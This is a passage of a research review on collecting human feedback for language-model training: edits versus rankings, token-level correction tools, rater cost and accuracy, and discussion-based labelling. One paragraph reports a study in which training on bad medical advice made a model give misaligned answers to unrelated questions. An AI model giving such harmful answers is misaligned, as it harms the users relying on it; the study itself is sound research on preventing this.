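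Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare imitation, preference pairs and costs in a single theory. Someone edits a model's drafts for their own use, and the model should learn to write drafts that need less editing. The central assumption is a balance between edits in opposite directions:

chance of editing A into B / chance of editing B into A = π*(B) / π*(A)

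Here π* is the ideal policy, so people edit text towards what it would be more likely to write. Edited pairs then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with expected editing costs in place of scores. Misra and colleagues also assume that each edit has at least a probability γ of producing the ideal answer.

Under these assumptions, imitation can leave an error that more data won't remove. The upper limit on this error grows with (1 − γ) × D, where D is the distance between the starting model and the ideal one. If people fix everything at once, γ is close to 1 and the error nearly vanishes. If they fix one problem at a time, the model learns to write half-corrected text. Preference pairs avoid this because they only require the edited text to be better than the original, but they need more data when the edited texts differ a lot from what the trained model might write. Learning from costs works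 best when the cost follows a simple rule and the starting model already produces ideal answers reasonably often.

In the experiments, a language model played the user, with hidden style preferences that depended on the topic. A strong user edited each draft to satisfy every preference, while a weak user edited it to satisfy only some. Every test used the strong user. The table shows how much editing each trained model's drafts needed, measured as edit distance divided by draft length, so lower is better.

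| Training method | Summaries, edits by strong user | Summaries, edits by weak user | Emails, edits by strong user | Emails, edits by weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation improved summaries a great deal when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. DPO did better with partial edits, but with thorough ones it made summaries worse than no training did. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, which may partly explain the worse summaries, although Misra and colleagues cut off long repetitions before measuring. Combining the losses worked best by far for summaries, but it did worse than DPO alone on emails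 when the edits were partial.

No single conversion worked best in every case, so a developer would have to test several on the task at hand. Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost method because the version in their theory is too hard to compute. All of these methods trained the writing model directly, so the results might differ for a separate reward model.

### When the pair teaches the wrong preference

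In a pair made from a correction, every change counts as an improvement, which is wrong when the editor has over-edited. When the translator in the earlier experiment replaced a good "Es war" with a roundabout phrase, a reward model trained on the resulting pair would have learned to prefer the roundabout phrase. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether an editor had fixed an error or followed a personal preference.

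Some false preferences may come from errors that many people make. Deleting a doubtful sentence is easier than repairing it, so people may cut text more readily than they add it, whichever version is better. This would violate Misra and colleagues' balance assumption. HelpSteer3 shows signs of this tendency. Some editors ignored the raters' comments and made the changes they themselves thought necessary. Their edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while acceptable edits of the same answers lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to deleting being easier. A reward model trained on the bad edits could learn to prefer short answers only because they took editors less work.

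For programming, the bias could instead favour longer answers. Editors made these answers 35 per cent longer on average, probably by adding comments and explanations to the code. Some of the additions may be improvements, but if nearly every corrected program is longer than the original, a reward model can rank the pairs correctly by length alone, regardless of whether the code works.

If the better text always contains human wording and the worse one never does, a reward model can succeed by detecting human writing instead of judging quality. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, provide the best evidence on this risk. They trained reward models on 1,000 paragraphs written by language models and edited by experts, then tested them on five sets of writing comparisons.

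| Texts to compare | Best edit-trained reward model | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written against AI-written | 99.8% | 100% |
| Human-written against human-written | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| AI-written against AI-written | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| All five sets | 74.3% | 65.0% |

The detector, a commercial product for spotting AI-generated text, scored 65 per cent overall without any training to judge quality. The near-perfect result in the top row is therefore weak evidence that the reward model could recognise good writing. The weak result for AI-written pairs is more worrying, because in reinforcement learning every text the reward model scores comes from a model. However, that set used votes from the public, whose taste may differ from that of the experts who did the editing.

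The reward model had learned to do more than detect human writing, since it did much better than the detector at comparing two human-written texts. In a separate test, nine experienced writers ranked AI drafts and AI-edited versions, none written by a person, and agreed with the reward model 66 per cent of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues also applied the experts' edits to drafts one at a time and found that each raised the median score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This may show sensitivity to quality, but each edit also added human wording, so a detector might have behaved the same way.

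HelpSteer3 includes a partial safeguard. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer an acceptable edit of an answer to both the unedited answer and a bad edit. People made both edits, so the reward model could not choose between them by detecting human editing. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the editing model from returning answers unchanged. The score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult prompts, rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error.

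The raters' written comments seem to have mattered too. An editing model trained without them scored 84.5 on the same test, no better than the unedited answers, which scored 85.0. Comments give the model the reason for an edit, which may not be clear from the edited text. Wang and colleagues did not train a comparable reward model on rankings, so their results don't show that corrections work better than rankings.

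### Text the model would not have written

A heavily rewritten answer is no longer on-policy data, which is text that the model in training (the policy) would be likely to produce. A reward model will later have to score the policy's outputs, and it may learn little about choosing between two of them from a comparison between a model's answer and an elegant human rewrite. A model trained to imitate the rewrite may pick up habits of expression or reasoning that don't fit what it already does well.

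Yakovleva and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. When they trained their model to imitate complete answers from GPT-5, it followed instructions 92 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems fell from 61 to 43 per cent. When they trained it on its own texts with small corrections, accuracy stayed at 61 per cent if the model imitated the whole text and fell to 57 per cent if it learned only the replaced tokens. They attribute the loss from imitating GPT-5 to a mismatch in how the two models reason. The experiment didn't include text rewritten by people, which might cause more damage or less.

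Even small corrections can go out of date, because a model that has learned from them makes different mistakes. In the same experiment, correcting the current model's outputs throughout training raised compliance to 97 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for a fixed set of corrections. But the fixed set did better on new kinds of instruction, with 68 per cent compared with 34 per cent. Fresh corrections may focus training on the few mistakes that remain, so that the model learns fewer general lessons.

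Asking raters to change as little as possible would keep corrections closer to what the model would write and reduce false preferences. But it would also produce nearly identical pairs, which standard reward model training uses least well. A developer who gives raters this instruction should therefore adjust the training method, for example by giving extra weight to close pairs or to the changed words.

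### Corrections without a human corrector

A thumbs down lets a developer discard a bad answer, while a correction also supplies a good one to replace it. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) measures how much the replacement adds. The original training data mixed 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with as many ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Epifano either deleted some of the bad examples or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions, and repeated each training run three times.

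| Share of bad examples changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

With no changes, 28.5 per cent of answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned. Deleting even half of the bad examples therefore achieved little, while correction had a clear effect. At the 25 per cent level, correction also improved the model's answers to new medical questions by 12.9 points more than deletion did, on a 100-point scale.

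A language model wrote all the corrections, so the corrected content was valuable without any effort from a rater. ICAP can't explain that benefit.

The evidence is weaker that the corrections had to address the original mistakes. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added correct answers to different medical questions, the rate was 23.1 per cent, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. In a smaller test on 10 per cent of the bad examples, rewording the advice without correcting it left the rate at 29.6 per cent, so new wording alone doesn't seem to help. Three runs are too few to rule out small effects.

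Having people write the answers gave no advantage either. In another test, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added answers to everyday questions, such as how to repair a bicycle. The rate was 26.3 per cent with answers that people had written on Stack Exchange and 21.8 per cent with a language model's answers. These people were not raters correcting a model, and the experiment trained a model by imitation, without a reward model. Still, developers could use a language model's corrections instead of human ones, presumably at a much lower price.

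## Time, workload and the return on a fixed budget

When a language model can't supply reliable corrections, a developer has to pay people for them, and a rater who spends ten minutes correcting one answer could have compared several others instead. Yang, Liu and colleagues at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, and Xiamen University built a tool for token-level correction. Their paper, *onPanda* (2026), gives the most detailed comparison of what raters' time yields.

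A rater using the tool reads the model's answer from the beginning and stops at the first token that seems wrong. Hovering over it opens a list of the model's 20 most likely tokens at that point. The rater clicks on a better one, or types a replacement if none fits. The tool then deletes everything after the correction, and the model continues from there. The rater repeats these steps until satisfied with the whole answer.

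In the pasta answer, a rater might stop after "because the air" and replace "is" with "pressure". The model could then continue with "is lower, so pasta cooks more slowly", removing the second error before the rater reached it. Someone post-editing the same answer would have to find and fix both errors. Yang and colleagues think this explains part of the time their tool saves, because an error often recurs later in an answer.

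### Three tasks on the same prompts

Three of StepFun's full-time annotators, none of whom had developed the tool, worked on 21 prompts that asked for an image description. For each prompt, one annotator ranked four answers and recorded whether the best was good enough to use as a training example. Another edited a single answer until it was good enough, and the third used token-level correction. The annotators swapped tasks between groups of seven prompts and rotated the order of the tasks, so that differences in skill and difficulty would roughly cancel out.

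| | Ranking four answers | Post-editing | Token-level correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Workload, from 0 (low) to 10 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Comparisons won against the other two tasks' answers | 28.6% | 54.8% | 66.7% |
| Prompts with a usable answer | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 6 | 0.95 | 7.43 |
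| Change in perplexity | −0.8% | +36.3% | +0.9% |

The median time for post-editing was twice that for ranking, but the mean was only 4 per cent higher. Ranking was quick on most prompts and very slow on some. Its mean was 684 seconds, and the 11 fastest rankings took at most 336 seconds each, so the other ten must have averaged at least 17 minutes. Yang and colleagues attribute the slow rankings to hard prompts, on which the rater has to review four long answers. Post-editing involves only one answer, and its mean was close to its median.

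The mean is the better guide to cost, because a developer pays for the slow prompts too. But with so few prompts, one or two very slow rankings could account for much of the difference between the two figures.

Ranking looks less efficient if the developer needs good answers for the model to imitate. It produced a usable answer for only 11 of the 21 prompts, or about 22 minutes of work per usable answer, compared with 12 minutes for post-editing and 9 for token-level correction. Post-editing and token-level correction produced a usable answer for every prompt, as expected, because the raters kept working until they were satisfied.

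If the developer needs preference pairs, ranking is much faster than post-editing. It took about 114 seconds per pair, compared with 748 for post-editing. Token-level correction was the fastest, at 69 seconds. But these pairs aren't equally informative. The six pairs from a ranking overlap, and the pairs from token-level correction usually compare one final answer with several of its earlier versions.

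Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, here the one that generated the original answers. Token-level correction changed perplexity by less than the normal variation between that model's own outputs, while post-editing raised it by more than a third. Token-corrected answers therefore stayed much closer to on-policy data than post-edited ones.

The evidence on quality is weaker. The win rates in the table come from GPT-5.5, which compared the final answers in both orders. When people compared the answers without knowing which tool had produced them, they preferred token-level correction to post-editing 54.8 per cent of the time. With 21 prompts, that is too close to half to establish a difference. It is safer to conclude that token-level correction saved time without an obvious loss of quality.

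The workload scores average the answers that three annotators gave to a standard questionnaire about their own employer's tool. One complained that ranking required them to "hold a very long context in mind". *DxHF* (2025) also describes comparing long texts as mentally demanding and says it leads to omissions and biases. Its interface splits answers into separate claims and highlights them to make differences easier to spot, so developers may be able to make ranking less tiring without replacing it.

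Each task also ran in a different program, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the interface. Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on the results, so the study doesn't show whether the faster corrections are also better training data. They expect the time savings to shrink when a model makes many mistakes, because the rater has to stop often to correct it.

### Earlier tools for translators

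Translators have used similar tools for decades, but the tools have not always saved time. In *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, Green, Wang and colleagues (2014) found that professionals took longer per sentence with an interactive tool than with post-editing, by 19 per cent from French to English and 22 per cent from English to German. All of them already knew post-editing, but the interactive tool was new to them.

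Practice seems to matter. Briva-Iglesias (2025), in *Human-centered, augmented machine translation*, followed 11 professional translators for two weeks. They were no faster with the interactive tool at first, but across three sessions that compared the two methods, they averaged 1,579 words an hour with it and 1,359 with post-editing, a gain of 16 per cent. They practised more with the interactive tool during the study, but had more experience of post-editing beforehand. *Synslator* (2023) tested ten translators over three weeks and found a gain of 13 per cent. Both gains are smaller than that of Yang and colleagues' annotators, who by the mean completed 38 per cent more answers an hour than with post-editing, so a developer should probably expect less than 38 per cent on other kinds of text.

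Green and colleagues also retrained their translation system on the corrections. For English to German, the share of words that translators had to change fell by 1.8 percentage points after training on the interactive corrections and by 0.7 after training on the post-edits. The interactive corrections reduced that share by less than 0.1 points when the training left out extra details from the interactive tool's log, such as which source word each translated word came from.

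### Locating the error and choosing the replacement

StepFun has used its tool for about 132,000 sessions of paid work on images, audio and AI agents, during which raters made about 388,000 corrections. In the answers they accepted, the model had generated 97.0 per cent of the tokens, while raters had selected 2.1 per cent from the list and typed 0.9 per cent. They accepted about half of the image descriptions and a quarter of the audio answers without correction.

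The production data also show why median times can mislead. The median image session took 1.65 minutes, but dividing total hours by the number of sessions gives more than 8 minutes. Unless the total includes work outside the sessions, token-level correction has a long tail of slow items too.

Around 85 per cent of the corrections were clicks on a suggested token. Chi and Wylie class choosing from a menu as active, so raters using the best-performing tool did mostly active work. Post-editors write their own replacements, which is more often constructive, but their task was slower, more tiring and produced no clearly better answers. This counts against using ICAP's ordering to predict which task yields the best text for the money. It is weaker evidence about the raters' judgement, because the model wrote most of the final text and nobody tested whether the raters had become better at evaluating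 answers.

Finding the error may be the demanding part. A rater has to realise that cold air is the wrong explanation to stop at "is" in the pasta answer, and the log records this reasoning only as a click. The list makes the remaining step easier because the rater only has to recognise "pressure", not recall it.

The tool also helps with the search by colouring each token according to the probability the model assigned it. One annotator checked the improbable tokens first because they were more often wrong. This saves time, but it could lead raters to overlook mistakes in high-probability tokens, which the tool marks in green.

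Raters often disagree about where the first error is. Yang and colleagues had four people independently correct the same answer to each of 21 prompts. Pairs of raters chose exactly the same position 31 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for random choices, and positions within four tokens of each other 44 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent. When two raters chose the same token, they agreed on its replacement in 69 per cent of cases, so only about one pair in five made the same correction.

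A correction implicitly approves everything before it, so if one rater corrects the tenth token and another the fiftieth, either the first made an unnecessary correction or the second missed an error. Training on only one rater's corrections would treat that rater's judgment as correct.

Models can't yet take over the search for errors. GPT-6, the best at this task, placed the error where the human rater did in 24 per cent of faulty answers. Two people agree only 31 per cent of the time, so the gap is smaller than it sounds, although the two figures come from different sets of answers. Models also found fault too often. Even GPT-5.5, the most lenient, accepted only 53 per cent of the answers that raters had accepted.

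### What a more accurate label is worth

Suppose that a slower feedback task does make raters more accurate. Whether it pays depends on how much information each label carries. Lahouti and Hassibi (2016), in *Fundamental Limits of Budget-Fidelity Trade-off in Label Crowdsourcing*, model raters as noisy channels, much as engineers model a telephone line that garbles part of a message. For a choice between two answers, a rater who is right with probability p, and equally reliable whichever answer is better, provides at most:

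bits per label = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A label that is right 70 per cent of the time carries 0.119 bits, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time carries 0.278. The more accurate label is therefore worth collecting only if it takes less than 0.278/0.119 = 2.3 times as long. At 90 per cent accuracy, a label carries 0.531 bits and could take up to 4.5 times as long as one at 70 per cent.

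If a quick comparison takes two minutes, a budget of 100 hours yields 3,000 labels. At 70 per cent accuracy, these carry 356 bits of information in total. If a label with 80 per cent accuracy takes four minutes, the same budget yields 1,500 labels and 417 bits. If it takes five minutes, the budget yields only 1,200 labels and 334 bits, which is less than the quick comparisons provide.

Whether a slower task is worth the extra time can depend on whether times are compared by median or mean. Post-editing took twice as long by the median, and a task that slow has to raise accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent to break even. By the mean it took 4 per cent longer, so raising accuracy to 70.4 per cent would be enough. These figures assume that each task yields a single label, but ranking four answers yields several comparisons, and editing an answer produces new text.

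Paying several raters to label the same item is usually a poor way to improve accuracy. If three independent raters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78 per cent of the time, so the developer pays three times as much for slightly less accuracy than the better label. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that labelling many items once is better than labelling a few items repeatedly, provided that the raters are good enough and new items are cheap.

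### When raters share their mistakes

These calculations assume that raters err independently. Lahouti and Hassibi justify this by saying that different people know different things, but many people share a preference for long answers. If the raters all make the same mistake, the slower task can be worth far more than 2.3 times the price.

Suppose that on one item in five, every rater picks the worse answer because it is longer. On all other items, each rater independently errs 12.5 per cent of the time. A single quick label is then right 70 per cent of the time, as before. Now suppose that a slower task stops length from misleading raters on half of those items, so that they all err on only one item in ten, and that the error rate on the rest is still 12.5 per cent. Its labels are right about 79 per cent of the time, and the formula suggests paying at most about twice as much for them.

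The table shows how often the majority is right if a quick label takes one minute and a slow one takes five.

| Time spent on each item | Quick labels | Slow labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 78.7% (5 votes) | 78.8% (1 vote) |
| 15 minutes | 80.0% (15 votes) | 86.1% (3 votes) |
| 25 minutes | 80.0% (25 votes) | 88.6% (5 votes) |

With five minutes of rating time per item, the slow task already matches the quick one, even though each slow label takes five times as long. With more time the slow task does better, because its accuracy can approach 90 per cent, while that of quick labels can never exceed 80. Raters don't normally vote this often on one item, but a reward model that pools thousands of similar comparisons is subject to the same kind of limit.

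The slow task is worth its higher price only if it exposes the shared errors. The earlier evidence is mixed, since translators kept some of the model's mistakes and crowd workers who had to enter correct figures became no better at spotting wrong ones. A developer could test this by having experts label a few hundred items and comparing both tasks on the ones that most raters get wrong. The comparison should hold the budget constant, as *Clean or Annotate* (2021) did when it used 12,000 annotations to label either 12,000 items once each or 4,000 items three times each.

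### Mixing rankings and corrections

A developer can use different tasks for different items. In *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a budget between detailed labels, which score an answer on several criteria, and cheap labels, which give only an overall score. In their model, if there are five equally weighted criteria and both kinds of label are equally noisy, buying any overall scores is worthwhile only when a detailed label costs more than 25 times as much as an overall score, because an overall score gives little information about each criterion.

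This result applies to a developer who wants to predict all five criteria. Many reward models need only the overall score, for which cheap labels are much more useful. The model also leaves out errors that affect both kinds of label on the same item. A practical alternative is to buy labels in small batches, train on different mixtures and use the results to choose the next batch. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) used this approach for outlining objects in images, and came close to the best fixed mixture, which was not known beforehand.

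Some companies ask raters to rank answers first and correct them afterwards. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), from a Chinese developer, describes annotators ranking several answers and modifying one only if the best falls below the required standard. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for questions about images, in which raters choose between two answers and may then fix inaccuracies in the one they chose. Meta kept editing optional because of "a trade-off between volume and quality in practice".

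Correcting failed answers also lets a developer keep prompts that would otherwise be discarded. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons, discards a prompt if any rater says that neither answer is valid. These may be the prompts on which the model most needs to improve.

Ranking answers before editing doesn't necessarily save time. In the StepFun experiment, ten of the 21 prompts had no usable answer after ranking. If repairing each of them had taken as long as an average post-edit, the combined method would have taken about 17 minutes per prompt, compared with 12 for post-editing alone. It would also have produced six comparisons per prompt, which justifies the extra time if the developer wants them too. Ranking two answers instead of four should take less time.

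Another design sends only difficult items to people. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair in a dataset and trained a reward model on those labels. They then found pairs where the reward model's scores contradicted GPT-4o's label or only slightly favoured it, replaced some of those labels with human ones, and retrained the model. Over several rounds, human labels for 6 per cent of one dataset raised accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. Each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label for a randomly chosen pair, and about 5 times as much on a second dataset.

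Choosing the right pairs was not enough by itself. The full method also counted each human label four times and left out many of GPT-4o's more doubtful labels. On the first dataset, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7 per cent with these two steps, 75.8 per cent without them and 75.7 per cent with no human labels. The experiment supports sending hard items to people, but it doesn't show that people should correct them, because the people in it only chose between answers.

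*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human effort to find a reward model's weak points. People carefully verify a set of comparisons, the developers see which ones the reward model gets wrong, and language models then label similar pairs. One human judgement can therefore guide the labelling of many other items.

Not every difficult item deserves more time, however. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) recommends setting aside a few highly ambiguous items when money is short, because labels for easier items improve overall accuracy more. This is compatible with spending more time on difficult items if the developer distinguishes questions with no clear answer from questions with an answer that people tend to miss. Correction can help only with the second kind. Raters disagree about both kinds, so disagreement alone is a poor way to choose which items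 get more time.

Disagreement also fails to reveal errors that everyone shares. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) offers another way to find them, by estimating how each label affects the reward model's behaviour. In a search for labels that made a model favour long answers, 47 of the 100 most suspect labels were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. For flattery, the figures were 55 and 33. A developer could send only the suspect items to a slower task.

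Corrections may need checking. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) argues that post-editing produces reliable preferences "by construction", because the editor changed the text to improve it. That assumption fails when editors over-edit. Another rater could test it by comparing the original and corrected versions in random order, without knowing which is which.

Checking every correction this way would probably waste money. Suppose that 85 per cent of corrections are improvements, and that the second rater picks the better version 70 per cent of the time. If the developer keeps only the corrections that the second rater prefers to the original, 93 per cent of those are improvements, but the developer discards 36 per cent of all corrections, most of which were improvements too. The expected information per original correction rises only from 0.39 to 0.41 bits, and the developer pays for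 an extra comparison each time. A better approach is to check a sample from each rater, and to retrain or replace those whose corrections often lose to the original.

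## Raters who discuss or work with an AI assistant

ICAP ranks interactive work above correcting an answer alone. Work is interactive only if both partners generate ideas and take turns building on them. Chi and Wylie accept a computer program as a partner if its replies respond to the content. If the ordering applies to raters, people who discuss an item should judge it better than people who work through it alone. The best evidence comes from crowdsourcing, where researchers turned to discussion because voting fails when most people are wrong.

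### Arguing about hard questions

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. Under the task's rules, holding national office in a country counted as living there, but working somewhere did not. One sentence mentioned Bush and "his secretary of state". A good explanation was that someone with a secretary of state must hold national office, while a poor one was just "He was president", which the sentence didn't state.

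Workers who only answered the questions were right 59 per cent of the time. Those who also wrote down their reasons, read an argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their answers were right 71 per cent of the time. More than half of this gain came before they read the opposing argument, as their initial answers were already right 66 per cent of the time. They may have thought harder because they knew they would have to explain themselves, or they may have learned from arguments about earlier questions. Either way, much of the gain didn't depend on an exchange about the question at hand. The exchange was also too short to count as interactive, since nobody could reply.

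Arguments can also mislead people. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer after seeing a bad argument as switched to one after seeing a good argument. Workers changed their answers 46 per cent of the time when researchers wrote the arguments, compared with 20 per cent when other workers wrote them, but the share of changes that led to the right answer was about the same. Showing workers arguments for both sides before they answered didn't help.

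The complete method kept only workers who wrote relatively complex explanations and asked for arguments only when they were likely to be needed. It reached 84 per cent accuracy on 20 especially hard sentences. For the same money, a majority vote reached 58 per cent, and a statistical method that gives reliable workers more weight reached 64 per cent. Extra votes stopped helping after three or four workers because the majority was often wrong. Workers took a median of 25 minutes with the complete method and 15 minutes when they only gave answers.

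*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single written argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed, and compared the two methods on similar questions about where people had lived.

| | Reading one opposing argument | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Average time per exchange | 14 s | 225 s |
| Payment per exchange | $0.05 | $0.50 |
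| Accuracy on later questions, answered alone | 69.3% | 73.9% |

Discussion improved accuracy about two and a half times as much as reading an opposing argument, but it took much longer. Workers in the discussion group had about one discussion per question, while those in the other group read an opposing argument on about three questions in four. At those rates, each percentage point gained through discussion took roughly nine times as long, not counting the time spent writing the first reasons. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the extra time to waiting for a partner to respond, and expect a version without live chat to take less time.

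In a second experiment, 12 workers solved word puzzles with up to ten possible answers. In a simple example, the player chooses from "business", "card" and "knot" the word that goes with "suit" or "tie" but not with "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", because business is related to corporations and a knot is a unit of speed. Accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent after discussion. However, the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without discussion, and workers earned extra for ending with the right answer. These puzzles also suit discussion unusually well, because someone who has forgotten that a knot is a unit of speed can recognise the mistake as soon as a partner mentions it. The error about air pressure in the pasta answer can be recognised in the same way, unlike a difference in taste.

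The last row of the table gives the results of a test of ICAP's original claim that people learn more from interactive work. Workers who had seen no arguments scored 66.7 per cent on the later questions, so the order of the three groups fits ICAP. However, the test had only four questions, and the differences were not statistically significant. *Working in Pairs* also found no lasting benefit from talking to a peer, although Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewing others' work improved later performance.

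### When discussion is better than more votes

Chen and colleagues recommend reserving discussion for test sets and high-stakes decisions, because a larger number of noisy labels may be better value for most training data. This is good advice if raters' mistakes are random, but not if raters tend to make the same mistakes.

In the earlier example, 60 per cent of raters preferred the worse of two answers because it was longer, and the majority of three was wrong 65 per cent of the time. If raters instead work in random pairs, both partners start out wrong in 36 per cent of pairs, both start out right in 16 per cent, and they disagree in the other 48 per cent. If the partner who is right persuades the other in four out of five disagreements, the error rate falls to 46 per cent. If good and bad arguments are equally persuasive, it stays at 60 per cent. Discussion can therefore reduce a shared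 error that voting would make worse, but only if raters who are right persuade their partners more often than raters who are wrong do. It doesn't help pairs who start out making the same mistake, because they have no reason to argue.

Some disagreements, such as those over offensive song lyrics, have no right answer. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier studies of deliberation focused mostly on correctness and assumed that people could resolve every disagreement.

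*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) used disagreements between crowd workers to identify ambiguous concepts. It grouped related items so that the person who wanted the labels could decide afterwards which groups each label should cover. This produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines. It cost more than ordinary crowdsourcing, but the groups remained usable if a label's definition changed. A version in which workers collaborated was more accurate and cheaper than one in which they didn't. The approach would suit raters who act as an extension of the designers, because designers often don't know exactly what they want until they see the difficult cases.

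### What agreement after a discussion is worth

In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used discussion to build a test for reward models that score edited images. Two experts looked together at five edited versions of an image, discussed the flaws, and ranked the versions once they agreed. They did this separately for how well each edit followed the instruction, how well it preserved the rest of the image, and overall quality. The rankings gave 3,072 preference pairs.

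As a check on the method, four experts ranked some of the images alone, and eight others ranked the same images in four pairs. The table shows how often all four individuals, or all four pairs, gave the same ranking, and how often each matched a majority vote.

| | All individuals agreed | All pairs agreed | Individuals matched majority | Pairs matched majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 90.3% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
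| Preserving the rest | 82.9% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 97.1% |

The largest gain was for preserving the rest of the image. Luo and colleagues explain that one person can easily overlook a slight distortion in the background. That is plausible, but two people would notice more even if they never spoke. Suppose each expert independently spots a distortion 80 per cent of the time. Two experts working alone then reach the same verdict 68 per cent of the time. A pair that reports whatever either partner sees will spot the distortion 96 per cent of the time, and two such pairs will agree 92 per cent of the time. Pooling two separate reports would have the same effect. To show that discussion itself helps, researchers would have to compare pairs who talk with pairs who work apart and pool their findings.

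Agreement with the majority vote is also weaker evidence than it looks. The vote included each pair's own ranking, and individual experts already agreed with the majority at least 95 per cent of the time. If most of the experts made the same error, it would count as the right answer.

Agreement between two raters is weaker evidence that they are right if they discussed the answers than if they decided separately. Suppose each rater is right 80 per cent of the time when choosing between two answers. If they decide independently and agree, they have a 94 per cent chance of being right. If one decides and the other goes along, they always agree but are right only 80 per cent of the time. A good discussion could raise that figure, but their agreement is no evidence that it did.

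This is a problem for ICAP as well as for statistics. A partner who only agrees isn't being constructive, so a label that records a consensus may come from one person's thinking. A transcript can help show whether both people contributed. Chen and colleagues read the chats about where people had lived and found that 78 per cent contained at least one objection, question, counterargument or reference to an earlier discussion. The rest contained none of these even though every pair had started out disagreeing, and pairs who start out agreeing probably argue less.

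Developers can avoid most of this problem by recording each rater's answer before the discussion starts. They can then treat agreement between those answers as independent evidence, and pay for discussion only when raters disagree. If experts have labelled some of the items, developers can also measure how often discussion changes right answers to wrong ones.

### What AI assistance adds

An AI assistant is always available, so raters don't have to wait for a partner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three levels of help by training a reward model on the labels raters produced with each. The scores are averages over several tests of reward models.

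| What raters had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Model-written notes as well | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The notes gave the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer to that prompt needed. Under the full protocol, raters had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, but they made the final decision themselves.

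The same people labelled a different set of pairs at each level. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels could therefore be due to the choice of pairs, and the further 0.7-point gain from the notes is barely larger than that difference. The 2.1-point gain from the last step is much more convincing.

This step is less clearly evidence for ICAP. A rater who looks up why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains might get the answer by reading a web page, which is passive. Another might work out the cause by questioning a language model and challenging its reply, which could count as interactive. The protocol allows both. The experiment also introduced the search engine, the language models and the rules for using them at the same time, so it can't show which mattered. Human judgement seems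 to have contributed, because a related test in which language models filtered the data without people raised the score by only 0.1.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways for people to work with an AI. Two education experts had written instructions for labelling what tutors do in lessons, and six language models applied them to transcripts. To improve the instructions, the researchers focused on cases where the models disagreed. The experts edited an AI's proposed revisions, answered an AI's questions about unclear rules, or labelled difficult cases and explained their choices. In the last two methods, an AI then used the experts' answers or explanations to rewrite the instructions. The table gives the best result for each method.

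| What the experts did | Accuracy of the models' labels | Hours per expert | Mental effort, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original instructions) | 53.4% | – | – |
| Edited an AI's revisions | 53.7% | 0.9 | 5 |
| Answered an AI's questions | 60.5% | 3.0 | 7 |
| Labelled cases and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The experts' editing was quick but added only about half a point to the 53.1 per cent that the AI's revisions scored unedited. Labelling with reasons took three times as long and gained 11.5 points over the original instructions.

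ICAP wouldn't predict such a gap, because editing a text and explaining a choice are both constructive. The gap may depend more on what the experts saw. The AI wrote its revisions without knowing which label the experts would choose in a borderline case, and the editors had to notice any wrong guesses in text already on the screen. When the experts labelled cases, they didn't see the models' answers, so those answers couldn't anchor them.

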